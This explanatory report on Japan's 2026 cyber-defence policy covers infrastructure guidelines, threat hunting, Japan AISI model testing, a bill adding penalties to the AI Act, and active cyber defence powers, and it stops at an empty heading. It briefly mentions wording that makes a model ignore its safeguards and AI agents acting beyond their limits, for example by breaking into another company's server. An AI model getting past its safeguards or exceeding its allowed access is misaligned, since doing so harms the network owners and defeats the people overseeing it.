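In August the government published draft guidelines with 150 measures to help ministries and industry groups write their standards. Jiji Press' *Japan Shows Steps to Protect Infrastructure from Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the drafters cautioned against "overconfidence" in closed networks and unusual technical designs. They asked companies to promptly strengthen their defences against attacks that use models such as Claude Mythos, in part by using advanced AI themselves. They also recommended ransomware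 insurance and asked companies not to pay ransoms. Since insurance may cover the cost of an attack but doesn't restore data such as a hospital's records, a company can refuse to pay with more confidence if it has backups that the attackers could not reach.

The Japan Foreign Trade Council, an association of trading companies, wanted the government to go further on this point. In its comments of 25 August, *「安全基準等策定ガイドライン（案）」に対する意見* (2026), it proposed keeping backups on several kinds of media, at a distant site, and in storage that nobody can alter. It also asked for guidance on accounts used by programs rather than people. These accounts may have wide access, and an attacker who steals the key to one can use it without tricking an employee. The government planned to publish the final guidelines by the end of September and apply the standards from October.

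### Searching for intruders

The headquarters also adopted a basic policy on threat hunting, which MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026) defines as searching systems for signs of compromise before damage occurs. Patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it to break in. As attackers exploit new flaws faster, more operators will install the patch after a break-in.

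An ordinary alarm goes off when security software recognises something as suspicious. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password may never set it off, because the password is valid and the intruder uses the same tools as real administrators. A threat hunter starts with an idea of what this intruder would do, such as connecting at night to machines the administrator never uses. The hunter searches months of records for that pattern, asks the administrator about each odd case and investigates those that nobody can explain. If the search succeeds, the team can turn the pattern into a new alarm.

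The headquarters' secretariat said investigators had found malicious software hidden for long periods in control systems at the deepest level of some computer systems. The policy covers government bodies, infrastructure operators and other companies whose loss of important information could seriously harm Japan. The government will offer them training and practice, share its analysis of attackers' methods, and exchange detection techniques with allies.

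Threat hunting works only if an operator has kept detailed records and has someone who knows what normal activity looks like. It suits large banks and power companies better than organisations that still lack a complete list of their equipment, which would gain more from starting with the basic controls.

### Organisations with few specialists

Hospitals face some of the hardest choices because they can't easily take patient records offline for an evening, and their equipment may run on old software that only the manufacturer can update. The FSA's advice to move people from other IT teams can't help a hospital with only one IT employee, who would also have to read the warnings, rank the flaws and arrange the repairs.

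The main help on offer is pooling. Under "Cybersecurity 2026", the government wants local governments, smaller companies, medical institutions and universities to share staff, expertise and technical systems, and to respond to threats as groups. For example, one team could monitor the networks of twenty hospitals. If those hospitals use the same records software, the team could assess a new flaw once for all of them. Somebody would still have to install the patch at each hospital, so pooling helps more with assessing flaws than with fixing them.

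The interior ministry plans to add the unified standards to its existing security guideline for local governments from October 2026. The current guideline concentrates on keeping attackers out of the network. In June, officials proposed adding more on what to do if attackers get in, including constant monitoring, better management of vulnerabilities and plans for continuing services in an emergency. Small towns would then have one familiar document to follow, but they may not have staff with the time to carry it out.

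Most small suppliers are not infrastructure operators, so the new requirements reach them through their customers. The government encourages these customers to set security conditions in contracts and to audit their suppliers. A supplier with ten customers could face ten sets of questions. The government is building a common scheme for assessing suppliers' security, which could replace many of these questions. If a hospital learns from an assessment that its software supplier's security is weak, the supplier still needs money and staff to improve it, and the hospital may have no other supplier.

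## Testing AI models, and the limits of a voluntary law

Critical infrastructure operators can prepare better if they know what AI models can do for an attacker. Under the Second AI Basic Plan, Japan AISI is to find this out by testing the models. It needs help from the companies that build them, but the AI Act lets a company refuse without paying a fine. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill to change this.

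### What Japan AISI is to do

The plan gives the institute four main jobs in cyber defence: measuring how well AI models perform at cyber tasks, collecting reports of AI flaws and incidents, helping the government share information in a crisis, and passing its findings to ministries. Japan's Cabinet Office describes all four only in general terms.

Testing AI models could give the plan's other measures a factual basis. If a test showed that a cheap model can turn a published patch into an attack within a day, the Financial Services Agency would have a reason to ask banks to patch faster.

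Flaws in AI models differ from the software flaws that Japan's reporting system has handled since 2004. For example, certain wording can make a model ignore its safeguards. Users usually can't fix such a flaw, and the developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter. The government wants the institute to exchange reports of flaws and incidents with other countries.

In a crisis, the institute might help investigators identify the model an attacker used, for example by giving the attacker's recovered instructions to several models and seeing which ones carry them out. The plan calls for "traceability" but does not explain it. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no records with the model's developer, so tracing will often fail.

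Akiko Murakami, who heads the institute, told the Expert Panel on AI Strategy in April that Japan needed its own ability to measure AI, with a separate yardstick for each field. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, she explained the institute's position using the "three lines" that companies use to control risk. The first line runs the business, the second sets limits and checks them, and the third audits the result. Murakami thought fixed rules could not keep up with AI. She wanted the first two lines to decide together what an AI system may do, and the third to use those decisions in its checks. She put the institute at "line 1.5", between companies and the ministries that supervise them. It would learn a lot there about how companies use AI, but might find it awkward to criticise a system it had helped a company approve.

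### How a cyber evaluation works

An evaluator has to choose a task, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and a human standard for comparison. In Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, the task had a clear end point. It also had separate steps, so the evaluators could record how far the model got when it failed.

The tools a model is given affect its score. A model that can run commands, read the output and try again will get further than one that can only write advice, so a low score may be due to poor tools.

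A model may take a different route each time, so evaluators repeat the test, but ten attempts are still a small sample. Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. The newer version succeeded six times in ten, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that the results on this network alone are only weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's three successes on a second network, where the earlier one had failed, strengthen that evidence.

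A success rate of 30% would be poor for an office assistant but is very useful to an attacker, who needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, this is about 83%. On a real network the attempts are not independent, because a defender who notices the first one can block the rest.

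Japanese officials used a stricter measure in an October paper for the government's new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. The news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, unrelated to Jiji Press) describes the paper in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026). Researchers time human experts on tasks of different lengths, then find the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 80% of the time. That length was about one second in 2019, one minute in 2023 and three hours in 2026. The officials took the data from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and said the length doubles about every seven months.

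Growth appears to have sped up, based on their own figures. The increase from one minute to three hours in roughly three years is a factor of 180, or about seven and a half doublings, which works out to one doubling about every five months. The measure is not specific to cyberattacks, and because it requires reliable success, it understates what a persistent attacker could get from the same model.

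The officials also argued that testing a model alone is not enough. An AI agent's safety depends on the software that runs it, checks on who is operating it, guardrails, limits on what it may do, evaluations, and logs of its actions. A model that is safe in a chat window may do damage if a company gives it an administrator's password. Japan AISI would therefore have to test some complete systems as well as models, which would take more time and require cooperation from the companies that use those systems.

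### Staff and access

Britain's institute has about 200 people. The July plan sets no staffing target or budget for Japan AISI, so readers cannot estimate from it how many models Japan's institute could test in a year.

Access to models matters as much as size. The British institute published its results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while the Japanese government waited eight weeks for access to the model. CAISI, the American testing centre, depended less on the developer's permission when it assessed GLM-5.2, because anyone can download that model.

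Britain had no dedicated AI law when it tested Mythos Preview, so a government can get early access without legal powers. Developers have a good reason to invite an institute whose staff may find problems that the developers' own staff missed. More specialists might therefore help Japan AISI as much as a new law would. But voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer, and sometimes its government, allows it.

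### When a developer says no

Suppose Japan AISI asks an American company for access to a new model a month before release, with the safeguards switched off, and the company declines. The institute can still buy ordinary access once the model is on sale and test what a normal user could do with it. It cannot test what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, or see the results of the company's own tests.

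Article 16 of the AI Act would not help much, because it gives the government no power to order a company to hand over a model or to punish it for refusing, as 日本時事新聞 explains in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The article requires the government to gather information on the development and use of AI, and to analyse cases in which people have infringed citizens' rights by using AI for improper purposes or in inappropriate ways. The government can then give companies "guidance, advice, information" and take other necessary measures.

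In its summary of the Act in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the Cabinet Office says that businesses "must" cooperate with government measures. This duty comes from Article 7, which applies to businesses that use AI in their work. It also carries no penalty, but a company that ignores it risks bad publicity and a worse relationship with the government.

Experts advising the government have pointed out two more gaps. The part of Article 16 on harmful cases assumes that someone has already infringed a person's rights, so it is unclear whether the government could ask for a report when harm is only likely. Industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, for instance by a bank, which leaves a model unregulated while its developer is still building and testing it.

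Officials wrote in November that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). They did not identify the companies or the investigations. This lack of cooperation supports the case for stronger powers, but the investigations may have had nothing to do with cyberattacks, since the government also uses Article 16 for other harms.

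### How penalties came onto the agenda

Before the Act was passed, a group of lawyers and academics had raised the idea of regulating the most capable models by law. Their February 2024 paper for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), noted that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal rules for such models. Three members of the group, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, now sit on the working group reviewing the Act.

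American policy turned towards economic and security interests in January 2025, before Parliament passed the Act that May, according to *AI規制・法令対応情報の収集・分析* (2026) by the AI Quality Management Initiative, a Japanese group that follows AI regulation. The European Union later began considering ways to simplify its rules. The group describes Japan's approach as soft law in practice, meaning guidance that companies are expected to follow without the threat of punishment.

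The Act provides for a review if circumstances change, and the government made that review part of the revised AI Basic Plan. When the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the draft on 10 July, Takaichi said she wanted to review the Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She did not mention penalties, and the plan's governance section proposes none for any kind of AI, including "high-risk" AI. The June draft treated the Act in the same way, so any press report that said it proposed such penalties was mistaken.

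The review began in earnest in October. On the 20th, the Cabinet set up the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council to replace an earlier body on digital reform. The council met two days later for half an hour. Its co-chair, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, promised an interim summary by the end of 2026 on three subjects: what an economy and government built around AI should look like by 2030, principles for reforming regulation, and ways to speed up adoption. Kihara asked Toshiharu Furukawa, now the minister for AI strategy, to review the AI Act and strengthen Japan AISI, but gave him no deadline. The council was to work out the details of AI governance only after the new year.

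The Expert Panel met on 26 October and spent most of its time on the picture of 2030. Officials also presented three working groups, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). One would consider amending the AI Act, another would choose indicators for the AI Basic Plan by the end of March 2027, and the third would deal with human abilities. Officials expect the council's final report around June 2027 and plan to use it in the next version of the plan, "AI Basic Plan 3.0".

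The working group on the law moved faster than the council's schedule suggested. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, leads the seven-member group. At its first meeting on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said that it was no longer adequate to debate simply whether to have more or less regulation. By 11 November officials had drafted a proposal for binding duties. Ifeng's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026) cites a Kyodo News report that the government would publish an overall reform plan by the end of the year. A fuller outline followed on 18 November, and the government presented the outline of a bill on 27 November.

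Takaichi had told a French-hosted conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan would revise its AI rules, including the Act.

### What the bill would require

The bill would apply to companies that provide highly capable AI services, including foreign companies with enough users in Japan. They would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The government could demand information from them, recommend changes and issue orders. The drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

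The working group divided AI into two levels of capability and risks into two kinds. It thought binding law was strongly needed for only one of the four combinations, highly capable AI that poses certain grave risks. Those risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

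Kyodo News gave two examples of the safety measures, according to Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). A provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about subjects such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It would also have to prevent the AI from acting outside its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's server.

Taken literally, the first example would hinder the government's other cyber measures, because a technician checking a hospital's network has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI already deal with this by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models, and the bill would have to allow such programmes.

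If a company's safeguards were weak, the government would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government could issue an order, and the company would face a penalty only if it disobeyed. Failing to make a required report would also lead to a penalty. The officials call these penalties "indirect" because they punish a company for defying the government, not for how it develops AI.

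This sequence gives a company time to correct a mistake, but it could be slow in an emergency. If a newly released model turned out to help attackers break into power stations, they could use it while the government was waiting for a reply to its recommendation. At the October meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety was at stake, but the November outline favours the indirect approach.

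The drafters still have to decide how capable a model must be before the rules apply. Europe and some American states base their threshold on the amount of computing used to train the model, measured in total arithmetic operations.

| | Models covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | General-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which the EU presumes to pose a "systemic risk" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
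| California and other US states | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | $1 million |
| Japan (outline) | Models able to play a central part in serious harm, with enough use in Japan; threshold undecided | ¥100 million and a year in prison, according to one press report |

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold. Some members of the working group therefore wanted to measure abilities directly. Japan AISI would be the obvious body to do this, and the outline includes a wider role for it, though how much wider is not specified. Companies would then need to know in advance which tests count and what score brings a model under the law. With only ten attempts per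 test, a model near that score could be covered after one round of testing but not after the next.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) is the only source for the amounts in the table's last row, and it also mentions on-site inspections. The amounts remain uncertain because neither the outline of 18 November nor the reports from Jiji Press and Kyodo include them. A fine of ¥100 million, about $628,000, would be small for the companies concerned. For a company with a turnover of ¥1 trillion, the European maximum of 3% would be ¥30 billion, or 300 times as much. An order made public might worry a large developer more than the fine, because banks and ministries would hesitate to buy from a company that had defied the government on safety.

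### Binding duties or voluntary rules

Anthropic's Japanese company, which the bill would regulate, is among the clearest supporters of binding rules. At the working group's hearing on 11 November, it said voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules, limited to developers of the most advanced models, along with government oversight. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked governments to recognise one another's evaluations, so that a developer could test a model once and use the result in several countries.

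Shishido made a different argument in a paper for the new council. He was concerned that AI might start to improve itself repeatedly and destabilise society. He thought the government needed legally required reports from developers so that it could assess the situation and inform the public quickly. A voluntary system is weakest in this case because companies have the most reason to withhold their worst news. Ikegai had raised a similar concern in April about relying on voluntary information under Article 16. At the same meeting, Yosuke Okada of ABEJA suggested that the government consider making safety mechanisms compulsory, with AI rather than people doing the checking.

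Jun Okada, the lawyer, was more inclined to work with the existing law. In April he asked the government to keep examining the Act but also to make the fullest possible use of it, including by quickly investigating serious violations. He was talking mainly about copyright, where a government can often persuade both sides to agree on a licence. Persuasion is less likely to work on a company that refuses to let anyone test a dangerous model.

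Miho Naganuma of NEC, who represents the business federation Keidanren on the working group, argued that companies were already improving their own controls. She thought that encouraging this could get results with less burden on business. Google told the hearing that Japan should avoid a rigid approach and not impose duties before a model's release. It wanted incident reports to cover only cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. That would limit the number of reports, but the government would not learn of near misses that could have warned other companies.

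These objections stem from a fear that strict rules would drive developers and investment away. The government shares this fear and still wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. In the November outline, officials wrote that regulating AI development as such would be inappropriate and that this basic policy need not change. Some members of the working group also worried that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

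There is little evidence so far that light rules have attracted investment. Japan had fallen further behind in private AI investment by 2025, but the Act took full effect only in September of that year, and investment also depends on electricity, chips and skilled people, so the wider gap does not show whether light rules work. Anthropic's support for binding rules suggests that at least one leading developer would not leave because of them. But a Japanese start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and testers that such rules require, as large companies can. The drafters have tried to limit this problem by leaving out less capable and specialised AI. They are also reluctant to place the same duties on companies that only build another firm's regulated model into their own products.

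For those companies, the government is continuing to use voluntary guidance. The communications and industry ministries plan to update their guidelines for AI businesses in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). The new version would advise developers, providers and users to give AI agents as few permissions as possible and to keep the ability to stop them when something goes wrong.

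Foreign providers are harder to regulate. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, told the hearing that if the law did not cover services run from abroad, the burden would fall only on companies in Japan. The drafters agreed that it should cover foreign services, but a fine has little effect on a company with no office, staff or assets in Japan. An American company with Japanese banks among its customers has much more reason to comply.

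Open-weight models are even harder to control because their developers cannot recall copies. Members of the working group also asked what to do when nobody knows who developed a model. The bill would therefore have the most influence over companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can already monitor and block their users, and very little over an attacker running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. Japan AISI can test open-weight models like this one without anyone's permission and warn operators about what they can do.

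## The state's powers to detect and disrupt attacks

Two laws give the Japanese government powers to detect cyberattacks early and to enter and disable the computers they come from, an approach called active cyber defence. Parliament passed both laws on 16 May 2025, seven months before the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan.

### Laws that predate the AI plan

The laws grew out of the National Security Strategy of December 2022, in which the government set the goal of matching the leading Western countries in cyber defence. An expert panel made recommendations in November 2024, and Parliament then debated the bills for more than 39 hours, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (National Cybersecurity Office, 2025). George Shishido, one of the panel's 17 members, now leads the working group reviewing the AI Act.

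Act No. 42 of 2025 covers reports from companies, a public-private council and the use of communications data. Act No. 43 amends older laws so that the police and the Self-Defense Forces can disable attacking computers. The AI Basic Plan affects how the government uses these powers, because ministers promise in the plan to make more use of frontier AI in cyber defence. The plan did not create or change any of the powers.

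Takaichi dealt with the AI measures and the new laws together at the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters on 31 July 2026, where she gave ministers three instructions, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded:

- Strengthen the response to advanced AI, including security inside the government and the repair of vulnerabilities at infrastructure operators.
- Speed up work under the active cyber defence laws, especially on the council and on disabling attackers' computers, in time for 1 October.
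- Make society as a whole more resilient. She called this a precondition for benefiting from investment in the 17 fields of the government's growth strategy.

The second instruction went to three ministers by name: Hisashi Matsumoto for cybersecurity, Jiro Akama for the police and Shinjiro Koizumi for defence. By the time the powers took effect, Toshiharu Furukawa had replaced Matsumoto.

| Power | Trigger | Approval | Independent oversight | Start |
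|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | An operator installs a covered computer, or discovers a breach or a warning sign | None | None | 1 October 2026 |
| Public-private council | A company agrees to join | The company's consent | None | 1 October 2026 |
| Communications data, by agreement | An operator signs an agreement | The operator's consent | Oversight committee | By 23 November 2027 |
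| Communications data, without consent | Suspected attack traffic that officials can hardly analyse in any other way | Oversight committee | Oversight committee | By 23 November 2027 |
| Disabling computers: police | Urgent risk of serious harm | Oversight committee, except in emergencies | Oversight committee | 1 October 2026 |
| Disabling computers: Self-Defense Forces | A highly organised attack from abroad on an important computer | Prime minister's order, then the same approval as for the police | Oversight committee | 1 October 2026 |

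The oversight committee, formally the Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Committee, is an independent body that has existed since April 2026. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members with the consent of both houses of Parliament.

### Registration and incident reports

The reporting duties apply to "core infrastructure operators", companies that the government has designated under the Economic Security Promotion Act. In July 2025 there were 257, including 64 in finance, 48 in electricity and 5 in rail. This group is narrower than the critical infrastructure operators that the government alerted in May. Hospitals, for example, are critical infrastructure but do not appear among the designated businesses.

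A designated company must register any computer whose compromise could stop or weaken its essential equipment. It gives the product name and other details to the ministry in charge of its sector, which passes them to the prime minister. If the company learns that someone has broken into such a computer, or notices certain events that could lead to a break-in, it must report this to both the ministry and the prime minister. *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026), an August newsletter from Watanabe's law firm, explains that companies that only do business with a core infrastructure operator do not have to register.

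The register could make the government's warnings more useful. If a flaw appeared in a remote-access device, for example, officials could look up which power companies have the device and contact them directly, instead of sending a general alert. The minister responsible for the device's maker can also ask the maker to take action. But according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, operators have six months to register the systems they already had on 1 October, so the register may be incomplete until about the end of March 2027. The government was also late with the details, and was still consulting on the report forms and guidance in mid-August.

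An operator that fails to report can be fined up to ¥2 million (about $12,600), but only if it ignores an order to correct the failure. Officials have proposed the same approach for AI developers in the bill to amend the AI Act.

Recorded Future expects attackers to respond by looking for entry points that the reporting duties do not cover, such as foreign subsidiaries, undesignated suppliers and employees' personal accounts. A company may have to report a break-in at a foreign subsidiary only once the attacker reaches a covered computer in Japan, possibly after weeks inside the group's network.

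### The public-private council

The government sends information back to companies through a new council, which replaces an older one. Its members are the heads of the relevant government bodies and any infrastructure operators and technology suppliers that agree to join. Members receive confidential information about attacks, and anyone who leaks or misuses it faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million. The government can also ask members for documents and other information.

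The secrecy rules let officials warn council members about a zero-day before it is safe to tell the public. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense*, an analysis on Nippon.com, predicts that the government will use the council to press operators to deal with zero-days quickly.

Officials prepare three versions of the information they hold. Government agencies may receive secrets and communications data, while council members may receive secrets but no communications data. All other organisations, which have the fewest specialists to interpret the information, get a version with neither.

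### Communications data

Attackers rarely connect directly to their target. They take over other people's routers and servers and pass their commands through several of them, often in different countries. The target sees only the last machine in the chain. The government hopes to find the machines further back by studying traffic on the networks between them.

One of the two ways the government can obtain this data is by agreement. An infrastructure operator or another user of telecoms services may let the government analyse its incoming traffic from abroad in return for the useful results. Either side can ask for talks. The other must take part unless it has a good reason not to, but it does not have to sign.

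The government can also obtain data without consent if the oversight committee approves. For traffic passing through Japan between two foreign countries, officials must suspect that a particular telecoms facility carries traffic related to an attack, and have no other practical way to understand the attack. For traffic between Japan and another country, they must also show that they could hardly prevent the damage without analysing the traffic. The power over traffic between foreign countries matters because nearly all internet traffic across the Pacific changes cables in Japan.

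A computer program then filters the data before anyone sees it. It keeps only technical information that appears to relate to an attack, such as internet addresses, times and commands to machines, and immediately deletes the rest. The program could keep an email's time and its route between servers, but not its subject line, text or attachment names. Email addresses also count as technical information, but officials must process them so that they do not identify anyone.

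The law excludes communications that stay within Japan from monitoring. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026), wrongly reported that the monitoring would cover them. The government defended the exclusion with police figures showing that 99.4% of the attack-related traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. But that figure is a share of packets, the small units in which data travels, and most packets are part of crude automated scanning, so it is weak evidence of where the few attacks that do serious damage come from.

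If an attacker abroad takes over a home router in Osaka and uses it to attack a Japanese power company, the government could obtain the attacker's commands to the router, because they cross the border, but not the traffic from the router to the power company. If the attacker's program needs few commands once it is running, as an AI agent might, officials will have less cross-border traffic to find. According to Jiji Press, in *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026), members of the ruling party argue that the present limits leave the government with too little information, and in November the government began discussing with them whether to include domestic traffic.

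None of this monitoring has started. The law gives the government until 23 November 2027 to start, so for more than a year officials may have to rely on incident reports, foreign governments and their own investigations to find attackers' computers.

### Entering and disabling computers

Since 1 October, police officers chosen by the head of the National Police Agency have had the power to break into a computer that is being used in an attack. They must have evidence or a suspicion that someone is using the computer this way, and serious harm to people or property must be likely unless they act urgently. They can order the computer's administrator to deal with the problem or deal with it themselves.

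The National Cybersecurity Office describes three steps for stopping an attacker from using a computer. Officers first log in remotely, for example by using a flaw in the computer. A computer that an attacker has already taken over probably has a way in that its owner does not know about. The officers then list the programs on it and identify the ones the attacker is running. Finally, they stop or delete those programs, or change the settings to keep the attacker out. In 2024 the United States did something similar to routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had infected. The routers belonged to ordinary users, and such an operation usually affects someone who has done nothing wrong.

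Officers normally need the oversight committee's approval first. If there is no time, they can act and notify the committee promptly afterwards. The committee can then make recommendations, but it cannot undo a deletion. No court issues a warrant. The software developer Jxck, in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), compares this to police taking a knife from a violent person, which they can also do without asking a judge. Jxck adds that companies cannot commission such an operation, but they can report a crime, and the police then decide what to do.

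Unless there is good reason to believe that the computer is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the operation. Entering a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. The government cites the doctrine of necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm the other country's essential interests.

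The Self-Defense Forces can join in if the prime minister orders it. The target must be an important computer belonging to the government, a local authority, a core infrastructure operator or certain defence companies. The attack must come from abroad, be highly organised and threaten serious harm to national security. The forces must also have skills or information that the police lack. The National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must request or agree to the order. The order also needs a Cabinet decision but not Parliament's approval, according to 日本時事新聞 (2026). The forces then work jointly with the police under the same approval rules. Separately, they can act to protect their own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

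A senior government figure told TV Asahi, in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026), that this power was the cyberspace equivalent of being able to strike enemy bases. The comparison conveys the political importance of the change but exaggerates the power, since the law allows officers only to do what is normally necessary to prevent harm, not to punish the attacker.

### The secrecy of communications

Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The main objection to the laws is that the government will collect data in peacetime, without consent, from people it does not suspect of anything. Many Japanese people use email and messaging services with servers abroad, so the exclusion of domestic traffic does not cover their everyday communications.

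In reply, the government points largely to the filtering and the committee's approval. Parliament strengthened these safeguards while debating the bills. It added a clause requiring officials to use the powers only as far as necessary and not to unduly restrict the secrecy of communications. It also required the committee to tell Parliament how many requests it received and approved, how often officers disabled computers without prior approval, and what its inspections found. The government must review the rules on reports and communications data about three years after the monitoring begins. An official who leaks a database of communications data faces up to four years in prison.

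These safeguards deal better with misuse of the data than with its collection. The program deletes most of the traffic, but only after the telecoms facility has sent it to the government. Technical information isn't always harmless either, since a record of which addresses someone contacted, and when, can reveal a good deal. Even an agreement with an operator involves only one party's consent and, as Jxck points out, nobody has to tell the person at the other end.

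Parliament will at least be able to see from the committee's figures whether the committee ever refuses a request. If the government extends the monitoring to domestic traffic, it will remove one of the limits it cited in defending the original law, and the remaining safeguards will have to protect far more people.

### Approval steps and automated attacks

Motohiro Tsuchiya of Keio University sat on the expert panel whose recommendations led to the laws. In an August 2026 interview with a Japanese broadcaster, he said the panel had not expected AI to become so widespread and powerful, and that Japan might have to rethink its defences (News On Japan, *AI Transforms Cyber Conflict as Deterrence Becomes More Difficult*). He thought incidents that once developed over hours or days might now require a response in less than an hour.

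In October Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack in which the attacker found a target and gained extensive access in under three hours, according to the South Korean news agency Newsis (2026). Japan's procedures could easily take longer. A company has to notice the intrusion and report it. Officials must then trace the attacking computer, decide whether the police or the Self-Defense Forces should act, consult the foreign minister and apply to the committee. In November Takaichi wanted information about incidents at core infrastructure operators to arrive within hours, or at least on the same day, according to 日本時事新聞's *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示* (2026). Even reports that quick might come too late for an attack like the one Microsoft described.

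In the government's outline of the bill for Act No. 43 (2025), the emergency exception applies to the committee's approval but not to consulting the foreign minister, so it removes only part of the delay. Since most attacking computers appear to be abroad, this consultation may delay urgent operations more often than the committee's approval does. It can be quick if the ministry has staff on duty at night with the authority to answer. But Mimura (三村, 2026) reports in *能動的サイバー防御の合同拠点を東京・市谷に整備へ* that the planned joint building in Tokyo for the police, the Self-Defense Forces and the NCO will not be ready until about 2032.

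How much the delay matters depends on the attack. A network of hijacked routers takes time to build and may stay in use for months, so officials can take a day for checks before dismantling it. In a three-hour break-in, the victim can usually do more by disconnecting the affected machines than the police can by tracing a server. Disabling that server might achieve little if the attacker's software can switch to another within minutes. The approval steps therefore suit the long campaigns that the laws' drafters had in mind, and removing the steps would not make the powers much more useful against the fastest attacks.

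Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October that the system might already be obsolete. He admitted that he had not thought of frontier AI when his party drafted the bill on active cyber defence it submitted in 2024. His main concern, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起* (2026), was that attackers can use AI without guardrails while defenders cannot. He wanted a law setting out when Japanese agencies and companies could use unrestricted models, in cooperation with American developers. He also warned that removing guardrails carelessly would create new crimes.

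Tsuchiya sees the same disadvantage for defenders, but he thinks they cannot leave the work to machines, because unexpected situations will still need human judgement. He wants many more trained specialists. One idea under consideration is to buy foreign companies with more advanced skills and send Japanese staff to learn from them.

### AI in the state's own response

Neither item (vi) of the plan nor the similar measure in Project YATA-Shield specifies which tasks AI should perform or whether it may take part in disabling a computer.

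AI could help most with the work before an operation. A model can compare incident reports from a bank and a port, find that both mention the same server, and match the affected product to the register. It could also help officers find a way into a hijacked computer and recognise the attacker's programs. The British tests suggest that frontier models do both tasks well.

Deleting those programs is riskier. A hijacked server may also run a clinic's appointment system, and a model that misidentified a program could shut that system down. The law gives the power to named officers acting under a superior's command, so a fully automatic operation would be hard to reconcile with it. AI could also complicate the filtering of communications data. The filtering program has to follow criteria set when the committee gives its approval, and a model whose selections could not be explained would be harder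 for the committee to check than a simple list of suspicious addresses.

More detailed plans for the Self-Defense Forces emerged in November. The government wants them to use AI to gather intelligence, assess the risk of attacks and decide faster, according to a Nikkei report that Taiwan's Central News Agency relayed in *日本擬擴大自衛隊職權 平時也能用AI防基礎設施網攻* (2026). The forces would also use AI in peacetime to search infrastructure companies' records and network traffic for intruders. Until now they have done this only in their own systems. A company would have to request the search, and the forces would still need its consent and an independent body's approval to examine the data. The government intends to include the policy in the national security documents it is revising by the end of 2026, and does not plan to change the law.

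## The autumn 2026 attacks and the emergency package

Japanese companies were already reporting more break-ins than usual when the police and the Self-Defense Forces gained the power to disable attackers' computers on 1 October 2026. Reports then rose steeply in the first half of October. The victims mostly reported leaks, or possible leaks, of customers' personal data. The government had written its critical infrastructure measures to address a different harm, the failure of vital services. On 6 November ministers adopted an emergency package and approved about ¥10 billion in spending from the year's reserve fund, according to ITmedia NEWS's *サイバー攻撃への緊急対策、「トップガン人材」チーム設立へ 予備費100億円支出* (2026).

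### The course of the attacks

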